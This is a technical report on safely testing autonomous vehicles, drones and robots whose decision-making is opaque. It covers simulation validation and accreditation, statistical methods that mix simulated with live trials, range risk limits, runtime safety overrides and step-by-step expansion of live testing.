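The Department of Defense wants the stated use of a simulation to cover the kind of problem, how testers will run the simulation, and what sort of results they want from it. When simulated results will replace live data in the final tests of a weapon or vehicle, the Department requires a more detailed procedure, set out in *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024). In outline, it goes like this:

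1. The agency responsible for the tests writes an accreditation plan, which states how much uncertainty it will accept in the simulated results.
2. The simulation's managers choose what to compare, such as stopping distance, and list the factors they will vary, such as speed and slope.
3. They calculate how many runs they need. They then collect live and simulated results under matching conditions, covering as much of the machine's intended use as possible.
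4. They estimate the simulation's error, improve the simulation, use it to predict the next live test, and compare again.
5. The agency decides whether to accredit the simulation. Testers normally have to wait for this decision before they make the simulated runs that count.

The managers are not allowed to validate a simulation with the data they used to build or tune it. If engineers adjust a simulation until it reproduces ten live runs, its agreement with those runs is very little evidence that it is accurate.

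### Which factors go on the list

The check depends heavily on the list of factors in step 2. DoD wants the managers to vary the factors "that affect DoD system performance" and to describe any missing ones that could significantly influence the results. For a missile, engineers can get most of the list from physics. Peterson, Neace and colleagues (2024) discuss simulations of air-launched weapons in *Achieving Accreditation Utilizing Model Development Indices and Model Description Reports*. They observe that developers must analyse and partly understand a system before they can imitate it, and must then decide which of its features to include. They quote a 1975 warning that there are "no magic formulas" for this decision.

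Testers of a black-box car lack that partial understanding, so their list of factors might include the height of the kerb but not a drop at the side of the road. Requiring them to describe missing factors doesn't help much, because they can only describe gaps they have noticed.

As a safeguard, the Department accredits a simulation only for the range of conditions in which testers have validated it. Officials may refuse accreditation where there are no live data. But testers describe those conditions with the same list of factors, so two roads with the same slope, surface and weather will count as the same conditions, even if one has a kerb and the other has a cliff.

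Engineers may sometimes extrapolate beyond the live data using "physical law" or other well-established knowledge. This is reasonable for the drag on a missile at a slightly higher altitude, but no physical law connects a car's decisions on one road with its decisions on another. The Department also lets engineers validate a simulation in parts when live data are scarce. They could check a lidar model in fog this way, but not the decisions the car's software makes from the readings.

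These rules apply to more than conventional weapons. In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense lists its general instruction on simulations among the policies for testing autonomous systems.

### Subtracting the simulation's error

Testing without any simulation takes a lot of live runs. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, reports that it takes about 356 trials of each version of the software to tell a 60 per cent success rate from a 70 per cent one. Most research studies report results from roughly 20 to 40 trials, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025).

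Badithela and colleagues supplement a small number of live runs with simulated ones, using a method called prediction-powered inference. Astronomers have used the same method to classify galaxies. People carefully label a small number of images, software labels many more but less reliably, and the astronomers use the images labelled by both to correct for the software's errors.

For a robot, the live runs take the place of the careful labels. Suppose an army wants to know a delivery robot's average score over a certain kind of course, where 0 is a complete failure and 1 a complete success. The testers draw courses at random and simulate the robot on N of them. They draw another n courses and run the robot on each of these both live and in simulation. Their estimate of the average live score is

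(mean of the N simulated scores) + (mean of live score minus simulated score over the n pairs).

Suppose the robot averages 0.80 over thousands of simulated courses. On 25 courses run both ways, it averages 0.84 in simulation and 0.72 live. The mean difference is −0.12, so its estimated live average is 0.80 − 0.12 = 0.68.

The correction works whatever the cause of the error. Testers don't need to know whether the simulated ground is too smooth or the simulated lidar too good, or which features of a course the robot relies on. They only need the paired courses to be a random sample of the courses they care about.

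### How good the simulation has to be

A bad simulation doesn't bias the estimate, but it does make it less precise. Let σ_L be the standard deviation of the live scores, σ_S that of the simulated scores, and ρ the correlation between the two scores on the same course. The variance of the estimate is

σ_S²/N + (σ_L² + σ_S² − 2ρσ_Lσ_S)/n.

With thousands of simulated runs, the first term is negligible. If the two standard deviations are equal, the rest simplifies to 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n. The variance from live runs alone would be σ²/n.

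In the example, let both standard deviations be 0.4. From the 25 live runs alone, the standard error (the typical size of the error in the estimate) is 0.4/√25, or 0.08. If the correlation is 0.8, the paired estimate has a standard error of

√(2 × 0.16 × 0.2 / 25) ≈ 0.05.

Without the simulation, the testers would have needed about 62 live runs to do as well. At a correlation of 0.5 the simulation doesn't help, and below that they would do better to ignore it, because the correction adds more noise than the simulated runs remove.

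They can avoid this loss by giving the simulation less weight when it is a poor guide. They multiply every simulated score, in both parts of the formula, by a weight b. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that the best weight is

b = N/(N + n) × ρσ_L/σ_S,

which makes the variance

(σ_L²/n) × (1 − ρ² × N/(N + n)).

This is never larger than the variance from live runs alone. With 25 pairs, standard deviations of 0.4 and a very large number of simulated runs, the two versions compare as follows:

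| Correlation | Standard error, unweighted | Equivalent live runs | Standard error, weighted | Equivalent live runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.025 | 250 | 0.025 | 256 |
| 0.8 | 0.051 | 62 | 0.048 | 69 |
| 0.5 | 0.080 | 25 | 0.069 | 33 |
| 0.2 | 0.101 | 16 | 0.078 | 26 |
| 0 | 0.113 | 12 | 0.080 | 25 |

So a mediocre simulation helps very little. Even with the best weight, one that has a correlation of 0.5 adds the equivalent of only eight live runs.

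In practice, testers have to estimate the correlation from their pairs. If they observe 0.8 in 25 pairs, the true value could easily be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.9, and the simulation could add as much information as six extra live runs or as many as a hundred. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, says it takes several hundred pairs to tell two correlations apart. Testers who choose the weight from the same small set of pairs can also become overconfident. When Badithela and colleagues checked a weighted method against a known answer, its intervals sometimes contained the true value less often than they should have.

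### Results from robots and cars

Two studies from 2025 tried this on real machines:

| Machine and task | Pairs | Correlation | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm trained on one object, moving many objects | 60 | 0.72 | Over 25% of live trials saved |
| Robot arm running a general model, four starting positions | 60 | 0.59 | Over 20% saved |
| The same arm and model, three starting positions | 60 | −0.05 | None |
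| Car passing other vehicles at junctions | 138 | 0.995 | As precise as 807 live runs |
| Four-legged robot following speed commands | 200 | 0.07 | Almost none |

The robot arm results are from Badithela and colleagues, who collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a digital model of each from a single photograph. In the first experiment, they tested how well an arm that had learned only to put a tomato on a plate would handle other objects. They tried each object from five starting positions and scored partial successes, such as grasping an object but failing to release it properly. With 700 additional simulated objects, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the average score was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from the live trials alone.

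That is a modest improvement, and running more simulations would not have helped much. Once there are enough simulated runs, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the differences between live and simulated scores, and only more paired runs would reduce it.

The second and third rows of the table show that the correlation isn't a fixed property of a simulator. Both used the same arm, software and simulator, and differed only because the researchers left out of one a starting position that was difficult both live and in simulation. The simulated results distinguished this position from the easy ones, but among the easy ones they didn't predict which objects the arm would drop. A team that measures a high correlation over a mixture of easy and hard conditions therefore can't assume it holds within the hard ones, which may be the ones that matter most.

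Luo and colleagues, who did the car and four-legged robot experiments, got by far the best result with the car. Their simulator rebuilt scenes from recordings of real drives in which the same driving software had controlled the car. The correlation was so high that the limit was the number of simulated runs, and they had only 781 besides the 138 pairs. With unlimited simulated runs, those pairs would in theory have been worth nearly 14,000 live runs. But a drive is unusually easy to reproduce when the simulator starts from a recording of it, at least as long as the car stays near the recorded route. The figure is probably not a good guide to what testers could expect on a route that nobody has driven.

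For the four-legged robot, the simulation barely predicted how closely the real robot would follow a command. To improve the prediction, the researchers trained a small network to estimate the live result from the simulated result and the command. This raised the correlation from 0.07 to 0.62, but training used 50 of their 200 pairs, and the variance of the final estimate fell by only about 6 per cent.

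### When testers can't make matched pairs

To pair a live run with a simulated one, testers have to start both from the same conditions. Chen and Weng (2026) point out in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* that this can be difficult or even impossible. Even in a simple block-stacking task, testers may need motion-tracking equipment to locate the real blocks precisely.

Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *X4Val*, got round this by training a network to predict from a photograph of the blocks whether the arm would stack them. They trained it on 5,000 simulated runs and then on 100 live ones, always checking its predictions on live runs left out of its training. They also photographed 200 more arrangements of blocks without running the arm, which took very little effort. They then used the network's predictions in place of the simulated scores, and the estimated success rate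 became more precise.

The same approach could help with software that changes often, since testers would otherwise need a new set of pairs for every version. The researchers used results from five earlier versions of a driving program to help assess a sixth. This cut the variance by 38.4 per cent, so 200 runs of the new version gave as precise an estimate as about 325 would have otherwise. However, these runs were simulated stand-ins for live ones. When the researchers used American results to help assess a driving program on recorded German roads, the variance fell by 15 to 20 per cent.

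Chen and Weng don't use pairs. To test whether a robot's average score could be 0.9, for example, a program starts with one unit of imaginary money. Before each live trial, it bets on whether the score will be above or below 0.9. If the true average is 0.9, the bets are fair, and the program has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning its one unit into 20. So if it reaches 20, the testers can reject 0.9 with 95 per cent confidence. They repeat this for every possible average and keep the ones they can't reject.

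The simulations only help the program decide how to bet. Poor simulations lead to losing bets and a wide range of possible averages, but the range is no less trustworthy. The testers can also look at the results after every trial and stop whenever they like. In experiments that included a humanoid, a four-legged robot and a mobile robot arm, the ranges were about 32 per cent narrower than those from established methods with up to 30 live trials, and about 10 per cent narrower with up to 10.

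Chen and Weng had no matching simulator for the arm and the four-legged robot, so they used invented distributions of scores. These still helped narrow the range, which means that a narrow range is not evidence of a realistic simulation.

### Live runs from the right places

These methods weaken the catch-22 because testers don't have to validate a simulation before using it to estimate average performance. The live results will correct the simulation's errors. Testers also don't have to know what the machine's decisions depend on.

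The live runs must come from the conditions testers care about. For example, live runs on streets with kerbs would correct the simulation only for streets with kerbs. Both papers by Luo and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation, and *Sim2Val* adds that real test programmes tend to favour interesting or dangerous situations over representative ones.

Suppose the testers instead draw 25 roads at random from all those the car will use, and 1 in 100 of those roads has a drop at the side. There is still a 78 per cent chance that none of the 25 has one. If the simulation gets such roads wrong, the average will be off by at most one percentage point, but the error on those roads could be much larger.

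Rare accidents are a problem for the arithmetic too. Suppose a robot makes 25 paired runs and never hits anyone, either live or in simulation. All 25 differences are zero, so the correction and its estimated standard error are both zero. The formula then returns the simulation's own accident rate, which might be 1 in 100,000, and makes it look very precise. But by the 3/n rule, 25 runs without a disagreement are consistent with the real and simulated robots disagreeing in as many as 12 per cent of runs. The betting method avoids this false precision, but with 25 trials its range would be far too wide to confirm a rate of 1 in 100,000.

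*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) describes how importance sampling can also guide live trials. Testers use the simulation to find the conditions in which accidents are most likely, then do more of their live runs under those conditions. This would make better use of a small number of runs, but test range operators have the most reason to forbid these runs.

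## Range approval and safety overrides

American test ranges have detailed rules for deciding whether a live test is safe enough to run. They mostly cover where a machine can go and whom it could hurt there, so testers may be able to get approval without knowing how the machine chooses its actions.

### Severity and likelihood

Safety engineers for the US military generally follow MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard (2012). The current revision dates from September 2023, according to GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). The Department of the Air Force (2026) still refers to the standard in the rules for one of its test centres.

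*MIL-STD-882E* (Gill, 2012) describes an eight-step safety process. Engineers write down their approach, identify the hazards, assess each hazard's risk, look for ways to reduce the risks, apply them and check that they worked. Someone with enough authority then accepts the remaining risk, and the engineers track it for the rest of the system's life.

To assess a risk, engineers rate how bad the accident would be, from negligible to catastrophic, and how likely it is, then look up the combination in a table. An accident that could kill somebody counts as catastrophic. For a truck's brakes, engineers can estimate the likelihood from how often similar brakes have failed, but they have no such record for the decisions of new software.

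Engineers therefore treat software differently:

1. They start with a hazard, such as the truck running somebody over, and rate its severity.
2. They rate how much control the software has over the hazard. The highest rating is for software that acts when nothing else could step in. Software gets the next rating down if an independent safety mechanism would have time to intervene.
3. The two ratings together determine how thoroughly the engineers must analyse and test the software.
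4. If they do all this work, they use the results to reassess the risk. Otherwise the hazard gets a risk level fixed by the two ratings, which is "high" for the worst combinations.

For those worst combinations, the work includes analysing the code, which is useful for a few hundred lines of braking logic but not for a neural network. A truck that relies only on a neural network to avoid hitting people would probably stay at high risk. Engineers who add an independent safety mechanism must still analyse the code, because the top two control ratings require the same work when a hazard could kill. It is often easier to remove the hazard by keeping people out of the truck's reach.

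### How much risk a range may impose

American ranges have agreed on numerical risk limits for missiles, rockets, artillery and space launches, published in the Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2023), or standard 321. A "casualty" here means a death or a serious injury.

| Limit | General public | People taking part in the mission |
|---|---|---|
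| Chance that a given person becomes a casualty, per mission | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected casualties in total, per mission | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| Expected casualties in total, per year | 0.003 | 0.03 |

A range that exposed the public to the maximum allowed total risk on every mission could therefore fly only 30 missions a year. The limits are advisory, and a range commander may exceed them for an important enough mission but must document the decision.

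Expected casualties are the probability of an accident multiplied by the average number of people it would seriously hurt or kill. If a rocket has a 1 in 100 chance of going off course, and would then seriously hurt or kill 0.02 people on average, the expected number is 0.0002, twice the limit of 0.0001. Moving the flight path over emptier land might cut the average to 0.005 people and the expected number to 0.00005, which is half the limit. Analysts would still have to account for uncertainty, which the Range Commanders Council acknowledges can span several orders of magnitude in a calculated launch risk. They may ignore it only if the result is below a third of the limit.

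The 1 in 100 figure in this example would come from experience with similar rockets. Nobody has comparable experience with a new black box, and by the 3/n rule testers would need about 300 trials without a failure to support even that figure.

However, the Range Commanders Council treats the calculation as a second choice. It wants ranges to aim first for complete containment, which means keeping every hazard inside an area that is empty or under the range's control. A hazardous operation contained this way may not need a risk assessment.

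### Where it can go and what it can release

Standard 321 doesn't cover drones, which have their own guidance in the Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018). It is meant to help a commander answer the question "Is this vehicle safe to fly on my range?" As far as people on the ground are concerned, there are three ways to get to yes:

- **Containment.** The drone can't leave an unpopulated area. The range checks that the area is empty, with a fence or by monitoring it, and considers which failures could take the drone outside. If necessary, it adds an independent and highly reliable system to keep the drone in.
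- **A low expected number of casualties.** This has to be less than one per million flight hours, and depends partly on how likely the drone is to crash.
- **Judgement.** If there are too few data for a calculation and containment is impossible, a commander with a compelling need for the test may accept the risk on qualitative grounds.

Containment is the best answer to the catch-22. If the machine can't reach anybody, range officials don't need to know how it makes decisions, only where it can go and what it can release, such as bullets, laser light or radio signals. They can assume that it will make the worst possible decision at every moment, and work out what would happen.

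The same arithmetic works for a truck, although standard 321 doesn't apply to trucks. Officials could assume the truck will try to leave the test area on every run, so they wouldn't need to predict its decisions. If the device that stops it fails 1 time in 1,000, and an escaped truck would hurt 0.05 people on average, expected casualties are 1 × 0.001 × 0.05, or 0.00005 per run. That is half the public limit for a missile test.

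The drone guidance takes a similar approach to unidentified hazards. Testers list the possible harmful outcomes and look for any that lack a barrier or a contingency plan. They can do this without knowing what might cause them. "The drone flies into the next valley" belongs on the list whether the cause is a software fault, a strange decision or a broken rudder.

### How an override works

Sometimes a fence is enough. A faster machine, or one that flies, needs a safety override, which does its work in a short loop:

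1. It measures the machine's position, speed and condition, preferably with its own sensors.
2. It calculates whether the machine could still recover safely if the override waited until the next measurement. "Recover" might mean stopping, circling or flying back.
3. If waiting would be too late, it takes control and carries out the recovery. If recovery is already impossible, it ends the run, for example by cutting the engine or opening a parachute.

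The Department of Defense calls this approach runtime assurance and describes the override as a "wrapper" around the autonomous software. The wrapper works with any software that can connect to it, however complicated, because it checks only what the machine is doing.

The calculation in the second step can be very simple. A vehicle heading straight for the boundary at speed v, with a delay t before the brakes engage and a deceleration a, needs a distance of

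v × t + v²/(2a).

At 15 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking of 4 m/s², that is 7.5 + 28.1, or about 36 metres. The override has to act at least that far from the boundary. Other conditions give quite different distances:

| Conditions | Distance from the boundary |
|---|---|
| 15 m/s, 0.5 s delay, 4 m/s² braking | 36 m |
| Speed of 5 m/s | 6 m |
| Speed of 30 m/s | 128 m |
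| Delay of 1.5 s | 51 m |
| Braking of 2 m/s², as on a slippery surface | 64 m |
| Software accelerates at 3 m/s² during the delay | 42 m |

The last row shows the worst the software can do before the brakes engage, if the engine's maximum acceleration is 3 m/s². The override's designers need to know that maximum, but not whether the software would ever reach it.

With a 36-metre margin along each side of a square field 200 metres across, the vehicle can drive at full speed in any direction on only about 41 per cent of the field.

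Aircraft are harder to contain because most of them can't stop. A small drone flying at 20 metres per second and banking at 30 degrees turns in a circle with a radius of about 71 metres. With a half-second delay before it starts turning, it needs about 81 metres to stay inside the boundary, or more if the wind is behind it. Cutting the engine may not help, because a drone that glides ten metres for every metre it descends can travel a kilometre from a height of 100 metres. A termination system may therefore have to force it down at once. The Range Commanders Council wants ranges to check that the rules for doing so don't create an unacceptable risk of their own.

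### TACE, a watchdog for drones

Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which does research for the US government, spent years demonstrating autonomous drones. One of them, Bill D'Amico, told Barton in an interview for *Testing Without Being a Tester* (2025) that observers would ask how anyone could know the drones would work. The laboratory responded with a test system called Safe Testing of Autonomy in Complex Interactive Environments (TACE).

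TACE's Watchdog, an onboard override, keeps the drone safe. Before a flight, the person in charge of the test sets the limits and what the Watchdog should do if the drone breaks each one. If the drone breaks a limit, the Watchdog cuts off the autonomous software and sends its own commands to the autopilot, usually to fly to a set point and circle there. It doesn't need a radio link to the ground. A human pilot can also take over by remote control.

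TACE also mixes real and simulated objects. A computer on the ground simulates other vehicles, friendly or hostile, and sends the drone data on those it might be able to detect. Software on board works out what the drone's sensors would register and passes this to the autonomous software. The drone can then chase or avoid simulated vehicles during a real flight, so testers can surround it with traffic without risking a collision.

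In *Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance*, Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues (2015) describe the first flights, at the Army's Aberdeen Test Center. They designed each flight to try to make a small drone break a limit. The limits included forbidden areas, a minimum distance from other real vehicles and a maximum bank angle. In one flight, the drone kept clear of the real vehicles while it interacted with a simulated one.

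*Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues, 2018) reports that the Air Force then tried TACE at Edwards Air Force Base in California. This time the Watchdog ran on a separate processor, so a fault in the autonomous software couldn't disable it. The team flew ten increasingly difficult scenarios, which now included losing the radio link. In one, two drones searched for a simulated ground vehicle. The first to find it sent the position to the other, which flew over to help and came too close to the first. The Watchdogs made both drones abandon the task and sent them to circle at different points.

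Scheidt and colleagues conclude that TACE provides "guaranteed safe testing". The flights do show that TACE can rein in a small drone when it breaks a specified limit. But neither team reports how far the drones went past their limits or how often the Watchdog intervened when it shouldn't have. The autonomous software at Edwards was also a stand-in rather than a developer's secret product.

According to Barton, staff at Edwards have since used the approach in two Air Force autonomy programmes, Skyborg and Autonomy Prime. The approach may be harder to apply to large aircraft. In *Experiences in Testing Autonomous Systems*, D'Amico and Young (2018) expected full autonomy in the near term for the smallest of the military's five classes of drone, but not for the three largest.

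### A termination unit on a crewed aircraft

A missile can't circle while its testers decide what to do, so the usual override is a flight termination system, which ends the flight. Traditionally, a person on the ground watches the missile's track and sends the command by radio, but this becomes impractical when the missile flies beyond the horizon. Some space rockets already carry units that can end the flight without a human command. Missile programmes have been slow to adopt them because the whole test plan would depend on the unit, and managers prefer older equipment that they trust.

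Agte, Santos and Marzolf (2026), in *Building Trust in Autonomous Systems through an Alternative Test Strategy*, describe an attempt to earn that trust cheaply. On 13 September 2025, they flew an autonomous termination unit on a crewed NASA aircraft that stood in for a missile. The unit ran safety software from the US Space Force and tracked its position by GPS. The team programmed it to send a termination command if the aircraft crossed a boundary or if the GPS signal was missing for too long. It was also supposed to disable itself once the aircraft passed a line called a gate.

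The pilots deliberately crossed the boundaries. The unit sent the right command each time, responded correctly to a simulated loss of GPS, and disabled itself at the gate. The radio equipment that reported its status delivered more than 99.99 per cent of the data, and the few gaps occurred when the aircraft banked and blocked its own antenna.

Agte and colleagues say the flight cost less than half as much as similar tests by traditional methods, though they don't give figures. The saving is plausible, since the aircraft landed afterwards and could fly again. For the same reason, the test didn't show whether the command would have destroyed a missile, because the team reproduced a missile's data connections but not its body.

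The trial is a good example of testing an override separately from the machine it will control. The unit follows a few rules about position and time, so testers could decide in advance what it should do at every point of the flight. They didn't need a missile or a black-box system to check whether it did.

### Harm inside the boundary

A safety override can enforce limits on things it can measure, such as stopping a gun turret from firing outside a set arc. It can't easily stop the turret from firing at a friendly soldier, because it would have to recognise friendly soldiers, which is the ability that the testers doubt in the turret. The override would probably need a neural network to do this, which would make it a second black box.

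On a range, testers can partly avoid this problem by giving every person and vehicle in the trial a device that reports its position. The other real vehicles in the Aberdeen flights carried GPS receivers and radios, so the minimum distance was easy to enforce. But a hiker who climbs the fence won't have such a device, so the range still has to keep the area clear by ordinary means.

Testers can also run the turret without ammunition. It aims at its targets and triggers its unloaded gun, so the testers can count its mistakes without hurting anybody. But they don't see what it would do after firing in a real fight, when smoke obscures its camera and the people it missed are running.

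Many machines could not do their job within the limits that make a test safe. A robot that carries wounded soldiers has to touch people, so an override that kept it two metres from everybody would stop it from carrying anyone. Range staff can start with dummies, but eventually somebody has to judge how the robot will handle a person.

### Evidence that the override works

The 36-metre margin is correct only if the vehicle brakes at 4 m/s². If wet grass limits braking to 2 m/s², the vehicle will cross the boundary at more than 10 metres per second. The override also relies on a model, which testers have to validate.

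Testing the override is much easier than validating a simulation for a black box. Testers know from physics that braking depends on speed, weight, tyres, slope and surface, so they know what to vary. A person can drive the vehicle while testers deliberately trigger the override. By the 3/n rule, they need about 3,000 stops without a failure to show that the override fails no more than 1 time in 1,000. At two minutes a stop, that takes 100 hours. The catch-22 doesn't apply because these tests don't require turning on the autonomous software.

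The override can also be simple enough to test thoroughly, like the train's braking module that Eder and colleagues analysed. The Range Commanders Council's drone guidance requires evidence that any necessary safeguard is reliable, and a separate hazard analysis for software safeguards. D'Amico and Young agree that developers of test tools should use stricter coding rules and mathematical checking methods, but warn that overly strict tools could dramatically slow the fielding of autonomous systems.

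Even a well-tested override may share a weakness with the machine. The Watchdog steers through the drone's own autopilot, so it can't help if the autopilot breaks. If both the drone and its override navigate by GPS, jamming could send the drone towards the boundary and also prevent the override from detecting the boundary. The earlier calculation for the truck avoids part of this problem by assuming that the truck tries to escape on every run. But the 1 in 1,000 figure still has to hold under the conditions in which the truck would escape, and its brakes or sensors may work worst then.

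The limits that an override enforces may be wrong or incomplete. The Department of Defense calls it a significant challenge to define a boundary of safe behaviour that has many dimensions and to check it in real time. Working out which combinations of speed, slope, load and steering angle will tip a truck over is much harder than drawing a line on a map. If the designer leaves out load, the override will permit some rollovers.

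### Behaviour that the override hides

The more often an override interrupts a test, the less testers learn. At Edwards, the two drones had just begun to cooperate when the Watchdogs sent them away. The testers learned that one drone would come too close to the other, but not whether it would have turned aside a second later or how well the pair would have tracked the vehicle.

Cautious limits make this worse. If testers set the override for a slippery surface, it will intervene 64 metres from the boundary. A vehicle that would have stopped by itself, braking gently at 3 m/s², would not have begun to brake until about 38 metres away. The testers would see an intervention every time and could easily conclude that the vehicle does not respond to boundaries.

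Interventions also make failure rates hard to calculate. If the override activates in 15 of 300 runs and the other 285 go well, the vehicle might have crashed in all or none of the 15 without it, so its failure rate over the 300 runs could be anywhere from zero to 1 in 20. Testers who count every intervention as a failure may reject a good vehicle. If they exclude the interrupted runs, they will calculate a failure rate of zero even for a vehicle that would have crashed in all 15.

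If the range is large enough, giving the machine more room reduces interventions. Testers can also replace the real danger with a simulated one, as TACE does with traffic. To test the car that finds the edge of the road by a rise in the ground, they could put it in a flat field and feed its software lidar readings of a mountain road with a drop beside it. If the car drives over the simulated drop, it is still on flat grass, so the override doesn't need to intervene. The test depends on the accuracy of the simulated readings, though, and a test with a real ditch half a metre deep would be more convincing.

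## Live testing in small, slow steps

If testers can override a machine or have a big enough empty field, they can begin live trials before they know how it makes decisions. They can then use each trial to justify a slightly more ambitious one. Porter and colleagues call this approach "likely impractical" for armed forces, because programmes already compete for budgets and range time. But the Pentagon now recommends a version of it, and the US Air Force has used it to put learned software in control of a fighter jet.

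### Correcting the simulation and the decision model together

Porter and colleagues give only the beginning of the cycle, in which a simulation earns a limited safety release. The Department of Defense fills in much of the rest in its 2025 guidebook. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. Testers build a provisional simulation, run the machine's real software in it many times, and write down how they expect the machine to behave.
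2. They use the results, along with precautions such as an override, to get a limited safety release.
3. They run a few live trials within its restrictions.
4. They compare the live trials with the simulation and with their own expectations, and correct whatever was wrong. They then repeat the earlier simulated tests with the corrected simulation.
5. They add new conditions, or more of the machine's parts, and apply for a wider release.

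Suppose a simulated truck stops for a barrel but the real truck drives into it. Both run the same software, so the simulation probably lacks something that affects the truck's behavior. If the engineers add puddles to the simulated track and the simulated truck now hits the barrel too, they have improved the simulation and learned that wet ground affects the truck's decisions. If both trucks stop when the testers expected them to carry on, the simulation may be fine, but the testers' decision model is wrong.

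The Department advises testers to start with a single component, such as a target detector and its camera, and work up to whole machines and then teams of machines. At each level, they run large batches of rough simulations to find the conditions where the outcome is uncertain, and save the expensive, realistic tests for those. Testers learn very little from a trial that the machine is sure to pass. Range safety offices are most willing to approve such trials, so testers may learn less from the early rounds than they would like.

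### The Army's four stages

Whitt and Bounker (2024), in *The Use and Benefits of Modeling and Simulation with Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a sequence of four stages for testing driverless vehicles. For a convoy, testers gradually replace simulated things with real ones:

| Stage | Decision software | Truck | Track | Rest of the convoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Software simulation | Real | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated |
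| 2. Hardware on a simulator | Real | Real, on a treadmill | Simulated | Simulated |
| 3. One live vehicle | Real | Real | Real | Simulated |
| 4. Live testing with an override kit | Real | Real | Real | Real |

In the first stage, developers can run thousands of scenarios on a powerful computer and fix the problems they find before anyone starts an engine. If a truck passes one stage and fails the next, testers know which change to suspect first. But the third stage changes a lot at once. In the Army's treadmill trial, the team switched off the truck's own sensors. A truck tested that way would first use them on real surroundings in the third stage, while driving around a track.

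The override kit for the fourth stage lets testers run the trucks without safety drivers. According to Whitt and Bounker, it is designed to stop a truck that leaves the permitted area, comes too close to something, develops an electrical or mechanical fault, or fails to respond to its own emergency stop. Stopping a truck that comes too close to something is the hardest of these tasks, because the kit has to detect the other object by radar or lidar.

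### How large the next step can be

Testers need a way to decide how far to widen each release. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) addresses a similar problem in medicine, which is how to find the best electrical stimulation for patients with spinal injuries without ever trying a painful one. Its method, SafeOpt, starts from settings known to be safe and gradually adds similar ones.

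To apply it to a vehicle, let f(x) be the safety margin under conditions x, with anything below zero counting as unsafe. The testers need a first set of conditions that they already know to be safe. They also need a limit L on how fast the margin can change, so that for any two conditions x and x′ a distance d(x, x′) apart,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′).

Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant. Measurements are imprecise, so let ℓ(x) be the lowest plausible margin at x, given the tests so far. The testers may add an untried condition x′ to the safe set if, for some x already in it,

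ℓ(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ 0.

For example, a driverless truck takes a bend at 5 metres per second and stays 3 metres from the edge of the track, give or take 0.5. The testers are confident that each extra metre per second can cost it at most 0.5 metres of clearance. The lowest plausible margin is 2.5 metres, and 2.5/0.5 = 5, so they may test at up to 10 m/s. At 10 m/s they measure a margin of 1 ± 0.5. The lowest plausible value is now 0.5, which allows only one more metre per second. If the margin keeps shrinking at the same rate, the next step is smaller still:

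| Speed tested | Measured margin | Lowest plausible margin | Highest speed now allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 3 ± 0.5 m | 2.5 m | 10 m/s |
| 10 m/s | 1 ± 0.5 m | 0.5 m | 11 m/s |
| 11 m/s | 0.6 ± 0.5 m | 0.1 m | 11.2 m/s |

This truck would stay on the track up to 12.5 m/s, but the testers will never get past 11.25 m/s, because at that speed the measurement error is as large as the margin. If they do four times as many runs of each test, they can roughly halve the error and reach almost 11.9 m/s.

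SafeOpt also chooses each test, picking the condition with the most uncertain margin among those that might enlarge the safe set or turn out to be the best. Sui and colleagues prove that if the assumptions hold, the method will avoid every unsafe condition for the whole run, with a high probability that the user chooses. It will also come close to the best setting it can safely reach. However, it can't cross a gap between safe conditions. If the truck wobbles off the track between 12 and 14 m/s but is steady again at 15, the testers won't find out that it is steady at 15.

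The number of tests and their safety both depend on L. With a more cautious limit of 1 metre per m/s, the testers would have to test at four speeds before they could go above 10 m/s. But if the limit is too low, they may have an accident. For example, if the margin falls by 0.4 metres per m/s up to 8 m/s and by 1 metre per m/s after that, it is −0.2 metres at 10 m/s, and the truck leaves the track on a run that the rule allowed.

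Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that any experiments to measure L would already have to be safe. Making them safe requires knowing L, so testers have to get it from somewhere else, such as physics.

The original method also requires a second number, which describes how complicated f can be and is even harder to know. As far as Fiedler and colleagues could find, every program that used SafeOpt had replaced the proper calculation of uncertainty with a rule of thumb. When they ran the method with such a rule 10,000 times on an invented function, 2,862 of the runs included an unsafe trial. Their version needs L but not the second number, and it still guarantees safety.

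SafeOpt treats each test as separate, but a vehicle has to pass through one condition to get to another. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) therefore extends the approach to moving machines and requires that the machine can always get back to safety.

### Why learned systems may break the rule

Engineers can often find a sensible L where a test depends on physics. A truck doesn't suddenly lose its grip on a bend because it drives slightly faster. But the driving software's decisions can change abruptly. The autopilot LMDrive, for instance, merged safely ahead of one car but stopped and waited when testers added another car behind it. If software steers left round a rock but steers right when the rock is ten centimetres further over, the clearance might drop from three metres to zero.

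Porter and colleagues treat such jumps as signs that the testers' decision model was wrong. This helps testers investigate a surprise afterward, but it doesn't make the step any safer, because the margin has still changed faster than L allows.

Testers may get little warning before a failure, as with the car that finds the edge of the road by a rise in the ground. Suppose they lower the kerb from 15 to 10 to 5 centimetres, and the car stays a metre from the edge each time. Then they try a road with no kerb, and the car doesn't detect an edge at all.

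The problem is worse if kerb height isn't on the testers' list, because smaller steps help only with factors that somebody measures. A street with a kerb and a road beside a cliff can then count as the same conditions, with a distance d of zero between them, and no value of L would protect the testers.

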